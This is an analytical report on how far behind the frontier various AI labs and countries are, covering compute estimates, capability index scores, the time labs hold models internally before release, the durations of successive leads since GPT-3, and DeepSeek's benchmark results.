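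Overestimates of compute also affect estimated growth rates, but the errors largely cancel in the growth rate of effective compute, which combines compute and algorithmic progress. Analysts attribute to algorithmic progress any capability gains that compute can't explain, so if compute grew more slowly than they thought, methods must have improved faster.

Kaplan's figure covers most but not all Claude models. Nesov thinks Claude Mythos and Claude Fable may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and considers a case in which Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26. The disclosure also comes from a single company, so it doesn't show how far off the estimates for OpenAI or Google are. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, partly because developers need it to find better methods.

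### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Two xAI models show most clearly that compute can fail as a measure of capability. Grok 3, announced in February 2025, used about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, almost 90 times as much as DeepSeek R1. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, R1 should have been 16 months behind. But R1 came out four weeks before Grok 3 and had a slightly higher ECI score, at 139.3 against 138.7. Even if the estimate for Grok 3 were ten times too high, xAI would still have used almost nine times as much compute as DeepSeek.

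Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a week after Grok 3, scored three points higher with about a tenth of the compute. Grok 4 led the ECI in July 2025, but GPT-5 overtook it after four weeks with less than a seventh of its compute. Epoch AI's compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, so that ratio is much less certain than the one for Grok 3.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes both Grok models as probably inefficient for their size. Effective compute could account for this, but only if an analyst knew how efficient each developer's methods were. In practice, the main evidence of that is how capable the models are. An analyst who corrects for efficiency therefore has to rely on benchmarks, and compute is no longer an independent measure.

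### American and Chinese compute

Chinese developers generally use less compute for their best models than American developers do. In the fall of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking had almost the same ECI score, about 145. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about four times as much training compute as Qwen3-Max and 16 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking. Those ratios, plus the time since GPT-5's release, give lags of seven months for Qwen3-Max and thirteen months for Kimi K2 Thinking, though the two models are about equally capable.

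In 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 10^25 FLOP of training compute was at least a tenth of what most Claude models used, but it may have been only a thirtieth of what Fable 5 used. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically.

Developers need compute for experiments and for serving users, as well as for training runs. Most of the compute that AI labs buy goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

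To compare total capacity, analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026 that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute capacity as China, and that its labs lead by six to nine months. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, a sevenfold gap equals about seven months of growth. The match with Wang's estimate is encouraging but weak evidence, because the formula for converting compute gaps into time is meant for training runs, and neither country puts all its chips into one run.

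The gap between individual data centers is wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They counted and measured its cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the chips inside could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably there. They concluded that the site was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equivalent in computing power to 81,000 H100s.

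SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity as Huawei's Horinger site. Cottier and Bye's 90 percent range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the true ratio could be from about 8 to 31, even if the figure for Colossus 2 is exact. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

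The gap between chipmakers is even larger. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) calculate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. But Chinese developers aren't limited to Huawei's chips or to data centers in China. They rent the equivalent of about a million H100s from foreign cloud companies in 2026, according to the South China Morning Post, as relayed in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). That is twelve times Horinger's capacity and almost as much as Colossus 2. The newspaper expects the rented total to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Ratios based on Chinese chips or Chinese sites therefore overstate Chinese developers' shortage of compute.

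### Why a fivefold advantage might give a short lead

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028. The group estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent, and it expected those shares to hold through 2027. Readers asked how a fivefold advantage in chips could produce such a short lead.

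The group answered that a country's total compute matters less than how much goes into a single project. American chips are spread over many companies. Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent. In the scenario, China begins pooling its chips into one national project in 2026. That project gets 10 percent of the world's compute, while the leading American project has 15 to 20 percent, only 1.5 to 2 times as much.

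The group also argued that algorithmic secrets leak because researchers change employers, companies publish papers, and outsiders can learn a lot about a model by using it. The scenario also includes theft of American secrets and model weights. All this keeps the two countries' methods close, so compute accounts for most of the difference between the countries.

If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, a 1.5- to 2-fold advantage amounts to a lead of only 1.4 to 2.4 months. If Chinese developers also adopt new methods three months late, the lag rises to between three and four months, which is within the group's range. The lead in the scenario is therefore plausible, provided China pools its chips.

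By late 2026, however, China's best models still came from competing companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. The group estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1 percent of the world's compute, a tenth to a fifth of OpenAI's share. If the two companies use the same methods, that ratio implies a lag of about six to eight months. This is close to Epoch AI's average of seven months for Chinese models and CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The compute shares are about two years old and the growth rates are uncertain, but differences in compute between individual labs explain the measured lags without assuming a national project.

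The group expects American compute to remain decisive only for some years. If the United States keeps enforcing its export controls poorly, China could make significant numbers of advanced chips by the early 2030s. The group thinks strict enforcement that also covers chipmaking equipment could delay this until the late 2030s.

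## Release dates and what labs have but have not released

Almost every lag described so far, including those in *How far behind are open models?* and those from yaroslavvb, is the time between two release dates. Epoch AI treats release dates as free of uncertainty. A release date shows when customers could first use a model, but the developer's staff had it earlier, sometimes by many months, and could already use it to write code, run experiments or search for security flaws. For that kind of work, the real lead is the time between the dates on which each developer could first use a capability internally.

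### The correction for holding time

Holding time is the time between a model being usable inside its developer and its public release. It connects the gap between two releases to the gap in development:

development gap = release gap + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

Suppose a leading developer starts using a model internally in January and releases it in April. A follower has an equally good model in August and releases it in September. The release gap is five months. The leader held its model for three months before release and the follower for one, so the development gap, from January to August, is 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 months.

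The time labs hold models back before release affects the gap only if it differs between American and Chinese labs. An analyst therefore needs to know how long both hold models back, and the Chinese holding times are unknown. scaling01 suggests that American labs test their models for safety much more thoroughly, which could add about a month to the gap. This estimate is a guess, and no published dates support or contradict it.

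Without those dates, an analyst can still put bounds on the development gap. If the follower holds its model no longer than the leader does, the development gap is at least the release gap and at most the release gap plus the leader's holding time. This assumption is plausible because a follower's model soon looks dated, so the follower has little reason to delay its release. It could fail if the follower lacks the chips to serve a new model to users.

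### Documented holding times

Developers seldom say when their staff began using a model, but a few dates have become public, nearly all from OpenAI and Anthropic. *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives two of the older dates. Anthropic itself published the date for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Earliest internal date | Public date | Holding time |
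|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | pretraining finished around August 2022 | released March 14, 2023 | about 7 months |
| o1 | precursor existed by November 2023 | preview released September 12, 2024 | about 10 months |
| o3 | announced December 20, 2024 | released April 16, 2025 | at least 3.8 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad mathematics model | summer 2025 | still unreleased in late August 2025 | unknown |
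| Claude Mythos Preview | in internal use February 24, 2026 | launched for selected partners April 7, 2026 | 1.4 months |
| Mythos class, as Claude Fable 5 | February 24, 2026 (Mythos Preview) | general release June 9, 2026 | 3.5 months |
| OpenAI's model behind the October mathematics papers | in use by October 6, 2026 | still unreleased on that date | unknown |

The internal dates mark different stages of development. GPT-4 still needed post-training in August 2022, so OpenAI's staff may not have had a useful assistant until later. For o1, Buck and Anders count from the first signs of the Q* project, but an early version of Q* may have been much weaker than the released model. The holding times for GPT-4 and o1 are therefore probably too long. The holding time for o3 is too short because OpenAI must have had the model before announcing it.

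Even so, corrections of this size can change a lag considerably. Epoch AI measured 14 months between the release of GPT-4 and the release of the first Chinese model to surpass it. Counting from the end of GPT-4's pretraining instead makes the lag 21 months, minus however long the Chinese developer held its own model before releasing it.

The table doesn't show how long developers typically hold a model before release. Its cases became known because the models were unusually strong or because the developer announced them early, and ordinary models probably spend less time inside the company. Buck and Anders think competition now pushes companies to release most models fairly soon after training and testing them. OpenAI could keep GPT-4 unreleased for seven months because no rival was close.

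### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview has the best-documented timeline of any recent model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company expected the model to be so capable that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use the model widely. The review was meant to check that the model would not damage Anthropic's systems. Staff got the first early version on February 24.

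On April 7, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to some organizations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. It decided against a general release largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a new model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the public. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to trusted partners, but has extra safeguards.

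Suppose a rival releases a model that matches Mythos Preview on December 9, 2026. The rival's lag is 6 months counted from the release of Fable 5, 8 months from the restricted launch, and 9.5 months from the start of internal use. If the rival's staff had used their model for two months before release, the development gap is 7.5 months. The formula gives the same result from the June date (6 + 3.5 − 2 = 7.5).

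scaling01 considered the February date but chose April 7, for two reasons. The internal dates of other models are unknown, so using one for Mythos Preview alone would have treated it differently from every model it was compared with. The version staff received in February may also have differed from the one Anthropic described in April. Most of the published test results do come from the final version, so the capability they show may have arrived some weeks after February 24. On the February date, scaling01's forecast that Chinese models will need eleven months to match Mythos Preview becomes more than twelve.

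Moonshot AI may already have caught up in hacking, since AISI found its Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking tests. If Kimi K3.1 Pro also matches Mythos Preview, Moonshot published the model's weights more than eight months after Anthropic's staff first had a model that capable. Anthropic's lead would be that gap minus the time Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it.

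A single model can also have different holding times for different abilities. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about hacking, they pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the public version is about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8. The June release therefore ended the holding time for most kinds of work but not for hacking, because Anthropic still offered the model's full hacking ability only to vetted partners. If an open-weight developer matches that ability in Mythos 5 and publishes the weights, the general public will get it from the follower before getting it from Anthropic.

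### How far ahead internal models are

People who follow the labs often assume that internal models are several months ahead of public ones. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, August 2025) argued that developers keep their leading models internal for months before release. Its main example was an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and would stay unreleased for months. The article added that a foreign government trying to reach the frontier by theft would have to steal such a model before its release, because stealing a public model would leave it months behind.

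The olympiad model shows that OpenAI was ahead of its own products in mathematics. It doesn't show that staff had something better for everyday work, because a model can excel at competition problems and be a poor general assistant. The more recent *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources and confirms that both companies had powerful unreleased models in November 2026. However, the employees' fear doesn't show how many months ahead those models were.

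Buck and Anders estimate that seeing 2.5 months into the future would be as useful to Buck, a well-connected safety researcher, as a job at a frontier company. Buck would foresee only what Buck would eventually learn without the job, including rumors. Much of the 2.5 months comes from knowing how companies train models to be safe, and Buck and Anders doubt that employees now learn about new capabilities much sooner than outsiders do. Using the figure as a holding time in the formula would therefore be a mistake.

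*Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex. He wrote in September that the company's Astra model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. Staff had become so productive that OpenAI moved some plans forward by six months, from the middle of 2027 to its developer conference. Those six months are a change in product schedule, not the time OpenAI held Astra before release or its lead over rivals. But they suggest that a developer can lengthen its lead by using a model internally before releasing it. For example, if staff work one and a half times as fast with a new model and keep it to themselves for three months, they gain six weeks of work on an otherwise equally fast rival.

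scaling01 thought withheld models explained why Kimi K3 seemed so close to the frontier in July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had presumably finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and with those models public, scaling01 argued, nobody would be talking about Chinese developers catching up. Later releases allow a partial check. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September, and Kimi K3.1 Pro equaled its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index 64 days after that. So on that scale, at least, a Chinese developer came close again after Anthropic had released the model. If Fable 5.1 was already usable in mid-July, the 64 days become about three and a half months, minus Moonshot's holding time. Both the short public lag and a much longer development gap could be real.

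The dated cases support a head start of several months for certain models, especially those that brought a large jump in ability, but they don't justify adding a fixed number of months to every lag. The only 2026 case with both dates gives a head start of six weeks to three and a half months, depending on whether a restricted launch counts as a release.

Holding times matter even more for comparisons among American labs, because the leads there are shorter. The median model at the top of the ECI stayed there for about seven weeks, less than half the 15 weeks between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April, with ECI scores of 157.7 and 159.4. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic already had in February, would score 161, above both. But the estimate's range starts at 158,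 below GPT-5.5 Pro's score, and OpenAI may have had stronger models of its own by then. Public rankings therefore don't show which company was ahead that spring.

### What changed in 2026

Until 2026, a release was usually a single event, and analysts might disagree about its date by a few weeks. Mythos Preview separated partner access from general access. In November, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

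This kind of pause makes followers look closer than they are. Suppose a leader releases a model in January and keeps improving in private, and a follower matches the January model in June. The follower is five months behind by yaroslavvb's rule and level with the leader by Epoch AI's. If the follower releases a better model in August, it has the best public model, even if the leader has had a stronger one internally since March. The effect is smaller when other leading labs keep releasing models, since most estimates compare the follower with the best public model from any of them.

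Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment and was not reacting to an incident. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

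Pausing releases lengthens the holding time but doesn't change the development gap, so the lead only appears to shrink. Delaying a training run can actually shrink the lead if rivals keep working. Outsiders who see only a late release can't tell which happened.

Six weeks is also an upper-end estimate of the time Anthropic gave up, since its other research continued. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, based on a model built by the AI Futures Project. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. A specific AI model may arrive six weeks late while the company's overall progress barely slows, because researchers keep finding better methods.

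Anthropic's third step was an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. This adds another internal date, since a model can be in use for other work before researchers may build its successor with it. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimated what such waits would do if companies kept to them throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

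| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait also generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The second delay is longer than the wait because slower research at one stage also delays the models that would have sped up the next stage.

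Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, goes further and proposes requiring a company to release a model publicly for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Labs would then lose the research advantage of keeping a model to themselves, and release dates would become a much better guide to who is ahead. But a model too dangerous to release could not contribute to its successor, and rivals could study each new model for three months before its developer built on it.

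### Evidence outsiders could use

The simplest evidence would be a date of first internal use in every system card, the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview included this date, which let readers calculate the holding time by subtraction. To make developers comparable, all of them would have to define the date the same way, such as the first day staff outside the training team could use the version that the company later tested.

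Regulators may already have some of these dates. Buck and Anders note that a California law, SB 53, requires companies to report every three months on the risks of models they use internally. Even a report that didn't state when internal use began would narrow the date to a three-month window. Amodei's proposed legislation would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, which would create a record of both dates. The public would benefit only if regulators or companies disclosed the dates.

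Outside evaluators can also help date a model. If a tester reports when access began, the model existed by that day, though staff may have had it much earlier. Government organizations tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic, and METR and AISI tested Mythos 5. Anthropic's chief executive says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have roughly the access of an employee. They could see when staff started using a model and whether a better one was already running. AI Frontiers suggested in 2025 that CAISI, which tests models before release, should start testing them earlier in development. The first dated evidence would then come closer to the start of internal use.

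Developers also reveal unreleased capabilities by publishing results. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch. The model therefore had this mathematical ability by that date at the latest. If a rival first showed the same ability in April 2027, it would be at least six months behind OpenAI in mathematics, unless it had also kept its model private for a time. This comparison needs a common test, and solved research problems make a poor one because they are no longer open when a rival attempts them.

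## Who has led since GPT-3 and how long each lead lasted

OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, found that DeepMind had a better model after 7 months, but that 23 months passed before anyone who set out to copy GPT-3 succeeded.

DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. It did not publish the Gopher paper until December 2021, which makes the lag 19 months by publication dates. Cottier estimates that DeepMind held its paper back for nine months and that OpenAI had held GPT-3's back for four. Measured from when OpenAI could have published to when Gopher finished training, DeepMind was about 11 months behind.

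Google's research lab, then separate from DeepMind, took about 18 months to produce PaLM, a better model than GPT-3. It already had the chips and the engineers, but Cottier thinks it had not realized how useful much larger language models would be until GPT-3 appeared. He estimates that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have needed about six months to make the same discovery, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 18 months.

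Smaller developers mainly lacked computing power and, after that, people with experience of large training runs. Meta published the first successful copy of GPT-3, OPT-175B, in May 2022. Its accuracy on 14 shared benchmarks averaged about 2 percent below GPT-3's, just within Cottier's limit for an equally good model. The project took only about 78 days, so the 23-month gap mostly reflects how late Meta started. EleutherAI, an independent research collective that relied on donated computing, also tried to copy GPT-3 but produced only a weaker model with 20 billion parameters.

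Meta gave OPT's weights only to researchers it approved. In November 2022, Cottier was 90 percent confident that nobody could yet freely download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. By that standard, open-weight models were already 30 months behind.

The Chinese lag depends on whether a model that works mainly in Chinese counts as matching GPT-3. Inspur, a Chinese technology company, announced Yuan 1.0 in October 2021, 17 months after GPT-3. It used slightly more training compute than GPT-3 and was probably about as capable in Chinese as GPT-3 was in English. GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University built with the company now called Z.ai, came out 27 months after GPT-3 and probably beat it in English too. But Cottier spent only about two hours on GLM-130B, and its developers had chosen which results to highlight.

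### Why GPT-4 stayed on top for a year

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and Epoch AI found that it had the highest ECI score for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on February 29, 2024. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, Claude 3 Opus scores 126.5 and GPT-4 scores 126.2, a gap much smaller than their uncertainty ranges, which are seven and nine points wide. No other company's model scored more than a point above GPT-4 until Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, 15 months after GPT-4.

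Google passed GPT-4 after 14 months with the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. An earlier version from February has no ECI score, so Google may have caught up sooner. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was the first open-weight model to pass GPT-4, after 16 months.

Epoch AI calculated a 14-month lag for Chinese developers from scores that have since been revised. On the revised scores, DeepSeek-V2, the strongest Chinese model of May 2024, is 1.6 points below GPT-4, and Epoch counts a model as level only if it is within one point. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came within a point of GPT-4 in June 2024, and its Qwen2.5-72B passed GPT-4 that September, 18 months after GPT-4's release.

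GPT-4 led for so long partly because its rivals started far behind and progress was slow. At the end of 2023, the best score from any other company was 121.1, for Anthropic's Claude Instant. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by only about 6 points a year, so the five-point gap to GPT-4 equaled about ten months of progress. OpenAI didn't raise the top score either. GPT-4 Turbo, announced in November 2023, scored 126.0, slightly below the original GPT-4.

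Epoch thinks it unlikely that any model from before 2023 led for longer, but its scores for that period are very uncertain. Cottier's dates suggest that GPT-3 may have led for almost as long. The first comparable model to become public, from the South Korean internet company Naver, appeared 12 months after GPT-3, and Cottier gave it only a 50% chance of being as good.

### The leaders since GPT-4

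The table uses Epoch's scores from September 1, 2026. The gain is the difference from the previous leader's score.

| Released | Model | Developer | ECI | Gain | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 14, 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 | – | 352 |
| Feb 29, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 | 0.3 | 40 |
| Apr 9, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | OpenAI | 127.6 | 1.1 | 34 |
| May 13, 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 | 1.2 | 38 |
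| Jun 20, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 | 1.2 | 84 |
| Sep 12, 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 | 6.6 | 96 |
| Dec 17, 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 | 6.0 | 98 |
| Mar 25, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.6 | 2.0 | 22 |
| Apr 16, 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 2.4 | 55 |
| Jun 10, 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 | 0.5 | 58 |
| Aug 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 2.5 | 61 |
| Oct 7, 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 | 0.3 | 42 |
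| Nov 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.1 | 2.8 | 23 |
| Dec 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 | 2.0 | 56 |
| Feb 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 | 1.2 | 28 |
| Mar 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 | 2.3 | 49 |
| Apr 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 3.2 | 47 |
| Jun 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 0.8 | 84 by Sep 1 |

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leading model has changed 17 times since GPT-4. In eight of those changes, OpenAI overtook its own model, so the lead passed between companies nine times. OpenAI led for 1,014 of the 1,183 days (86 percent) between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. Its longest unbroken lead after GPT-4 lasted 216 days, from o3 to GPT-5 Pro. Google's two leads lasted about three weeks each.

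Epoch counts even a slightly higher score as a new lead, so revisions to the scores can change who led. In Epoch's data from December 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored above o3 and led for four weeks that summer. Revised scores now place it just below o3, so it is no longer on the list of leaders.

The top of the index was just as close in June 2026. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160, Anthropic's first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the scores Epoch used to analyze how long leads lasted, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points, but by September Claude Fable 5 was ahead again, by 0.8. If Claude Fable 5 had scored one point lower, GPT-5.5 Pro would still have led on September 1, and its lead would have lasted 131 days, the longest since GPT-4's.

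OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 that July and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6, but neither passed Claude Fable 5. OpenAI then introduced GPT-6 Astra, which scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra also took about half as long per task, which matters to users but doesn't raise a score based only on accuracy.

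In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second. The two companies that shared the top of the ECI in June therefore still led, at least on this index.

### Months behind the trend line

A list of leaders doesn't show how close the other labs were. An alternative is to fit a straight line through the scores of successive leaders and measure how far behind it each lab is:

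months behind = (trend score on that date − the lab's best score) / trend points per month

The trend currently rises by 14 points a year, or 1.2 points a month. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 when the trend was at 154.1, so Google was almost a month behind the trend even though it had the best model. A lab can also be ahead of the trend, because the trend line runs through the middle of the leaders' scores.

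Between releases, a lab's best score stays the same while the line keeps rising, so the lab falls another month behind every month. A release can then shorten the lag by several months at once. Anthropic was 7.1 months behind just before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 1.2 months behind just after. These were its largest and smallest lags between April 2024 and February 2026.

The ranges in the table cover that period and use a slightly steeper line of 15 points a year. The last column applies Epoch's newer line to the scores available on August 13, 2026.

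| Lab | Smallest lag, 2024–26 | Largest lag, 2024–26 | Best model by August 13, 2026 | Lag on that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.6 months ahead | 5.7 months | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2.3 months |
| Google DeepMind | 0.6 months ahead | 7.2 months | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.2 months |
| Anthropic | 1.2 months | 7.1 months | Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 months |
| xAI | 1.0 month | 11.5 months | Grok 4.6 | 7.0 months |
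| Meta | 5.0 months | 19.5 months | Muse Spark 1.2 | 7.9 months |

A lab's largest lag depends on both how capable its models were and how long it went without a better release. xAI's lag peaked at 11.5 months in April 2025, just before the release date Epoch uses for Grok 3. xAI had announced Grok 3 in February, and counting from then would reduce its largest lag to less than ten months. Google was 8.4 months behind until August 13, when releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash cut its lag to 6.2 months.

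By August 2026, even Anthropic, the leader, was 1.7 months behind Epoch's trend line. Epoch had fitted the line to models released up to June and extended it from there, and no lab had set a record since then. Either progress had slowed for the summer or the next record was due. The gaps between labs are more reliable here than their distances from the line, because an error in the line's height affects every lab equally.

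### Whether leads have become shorter

Leads since GPT-4's have been much shorter, but they have not kept shrinking. Between February 2024 and June 2026, sixteen models took the lead and lost it. The median lead was about 48 days for both the first eight and the last eight. The average fell from 58 days to 46 because the three longest of these leads, held by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini and o1, all began in 2024. Claude Fable 5 then led for at least 84 days, as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

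A company can shorten its models' leads by releasing new ones more often. OpenAI put four models in a row at the top between December 2025 and April 2026. They led for an average of 45 days each, so OpenAI's lead as a company lasted 180 days. Google also sped up its releases in late 2026. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November, was only slightly better than Gemini 4 Carbon but cost about 17 percent less per task. When two companies are close, frequent small improvements like this make the lead switch more often, even if the gap between their abilities stays the same.

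The gap between the leading public model and the best one from any other company rose and fell between the end of 2023 and April 2026, rather than shrinking steadily. GPT-4 was 5.1 points ahead at the end of 2023. OpenAI's lead was 7.5 points when it released o1, 3.1 points with GPT-5 and 5.8 points with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. The April figure excludes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was already using internally. Claude Fable 5 reduced the public gap to less than a point in June.

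The frontier now rises faster, so a gap of the same size corresponds to less time. GPT-5.5 Pro had a larger margin than GPT-4 did, but it corresponded to only about five months, half as long as GPT-4's.

Epoch AI's early 2026 estimate of the average lag for open-weight models was about the same as its earlier estimate, so shorter leads among the top American labs don't mean that everyone else is catching up faster.

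### Different leaders on different tests

Anthropic's models have done better on software than one would expect from their ECI scores. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports that Claude Fable 5 solved 80.3 percent of the problems on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software engineering tasks, against 58.6 percent for OpenAI's model. LeoDex attributes the lower score to GPT-5.5 in one place and GPT-5.5 Pro in another. If it belongs to the standard GPT-5.5, the ECI gap between the two models is 3.8 points instead of 0.8, which partly explains the large gap on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.5 also seems unusually weak on this test, since the open-weight GLM-5.2 beat it despite a much lower ECI score.

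Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the ECI for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as the general index. For example, a model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well in mathematics as expected for a model with a general score of 160. A company that leads in one field can therefore trail on the general index.

The ECI also leaves out tests scored by head-to-head ratings, such as Arena. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was the top American model on Arena but trailed GPT-5.4 Pro by 3.6 points on the ECI, or about three months of progress.

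## DeepSeek V3 and R1 as a test of the estimates

In late 2024, measurements put Chinese developers roughly a year behind the leading American labs. By Epoch AI's count, a Chinese model had taken 14 months to pass GPT-4, and Epoch's November 2024 study estimated that open models were about a year behind closed ones. DeepSeek then released V3 on December 26 and its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), V3's reported training cost of $5.6 million challenged assumptions about the resources a frontier developer needs, and R1's low price added to the shock. Technology stocks fell sharply, with Nvidia down about 17 percent.

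The estimate of a year was probably already out of date. Epoch AI later calculated ECI scores that put Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, slightly ahead of the first GPT-4o, released only four months earlier.

### How the two models scored

DeepSeek compared its models with the best-known American ones in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself but took o1's scores from OpenAI, because o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

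| Benchmark | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 2024) | DeepSeek V3 | o1 (Dec 2024) | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 16.0% | 39.2% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 74.6% | 78.3% | 90.2% | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 759 | 717 | 1,134 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 38.8% | 50.8% | 42.0% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
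| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 16.0% | 45.3% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 49.9% | 65.0% | 59.1% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 38.2% | 28.4% | 24.9% | 47.0% | 30.1% |

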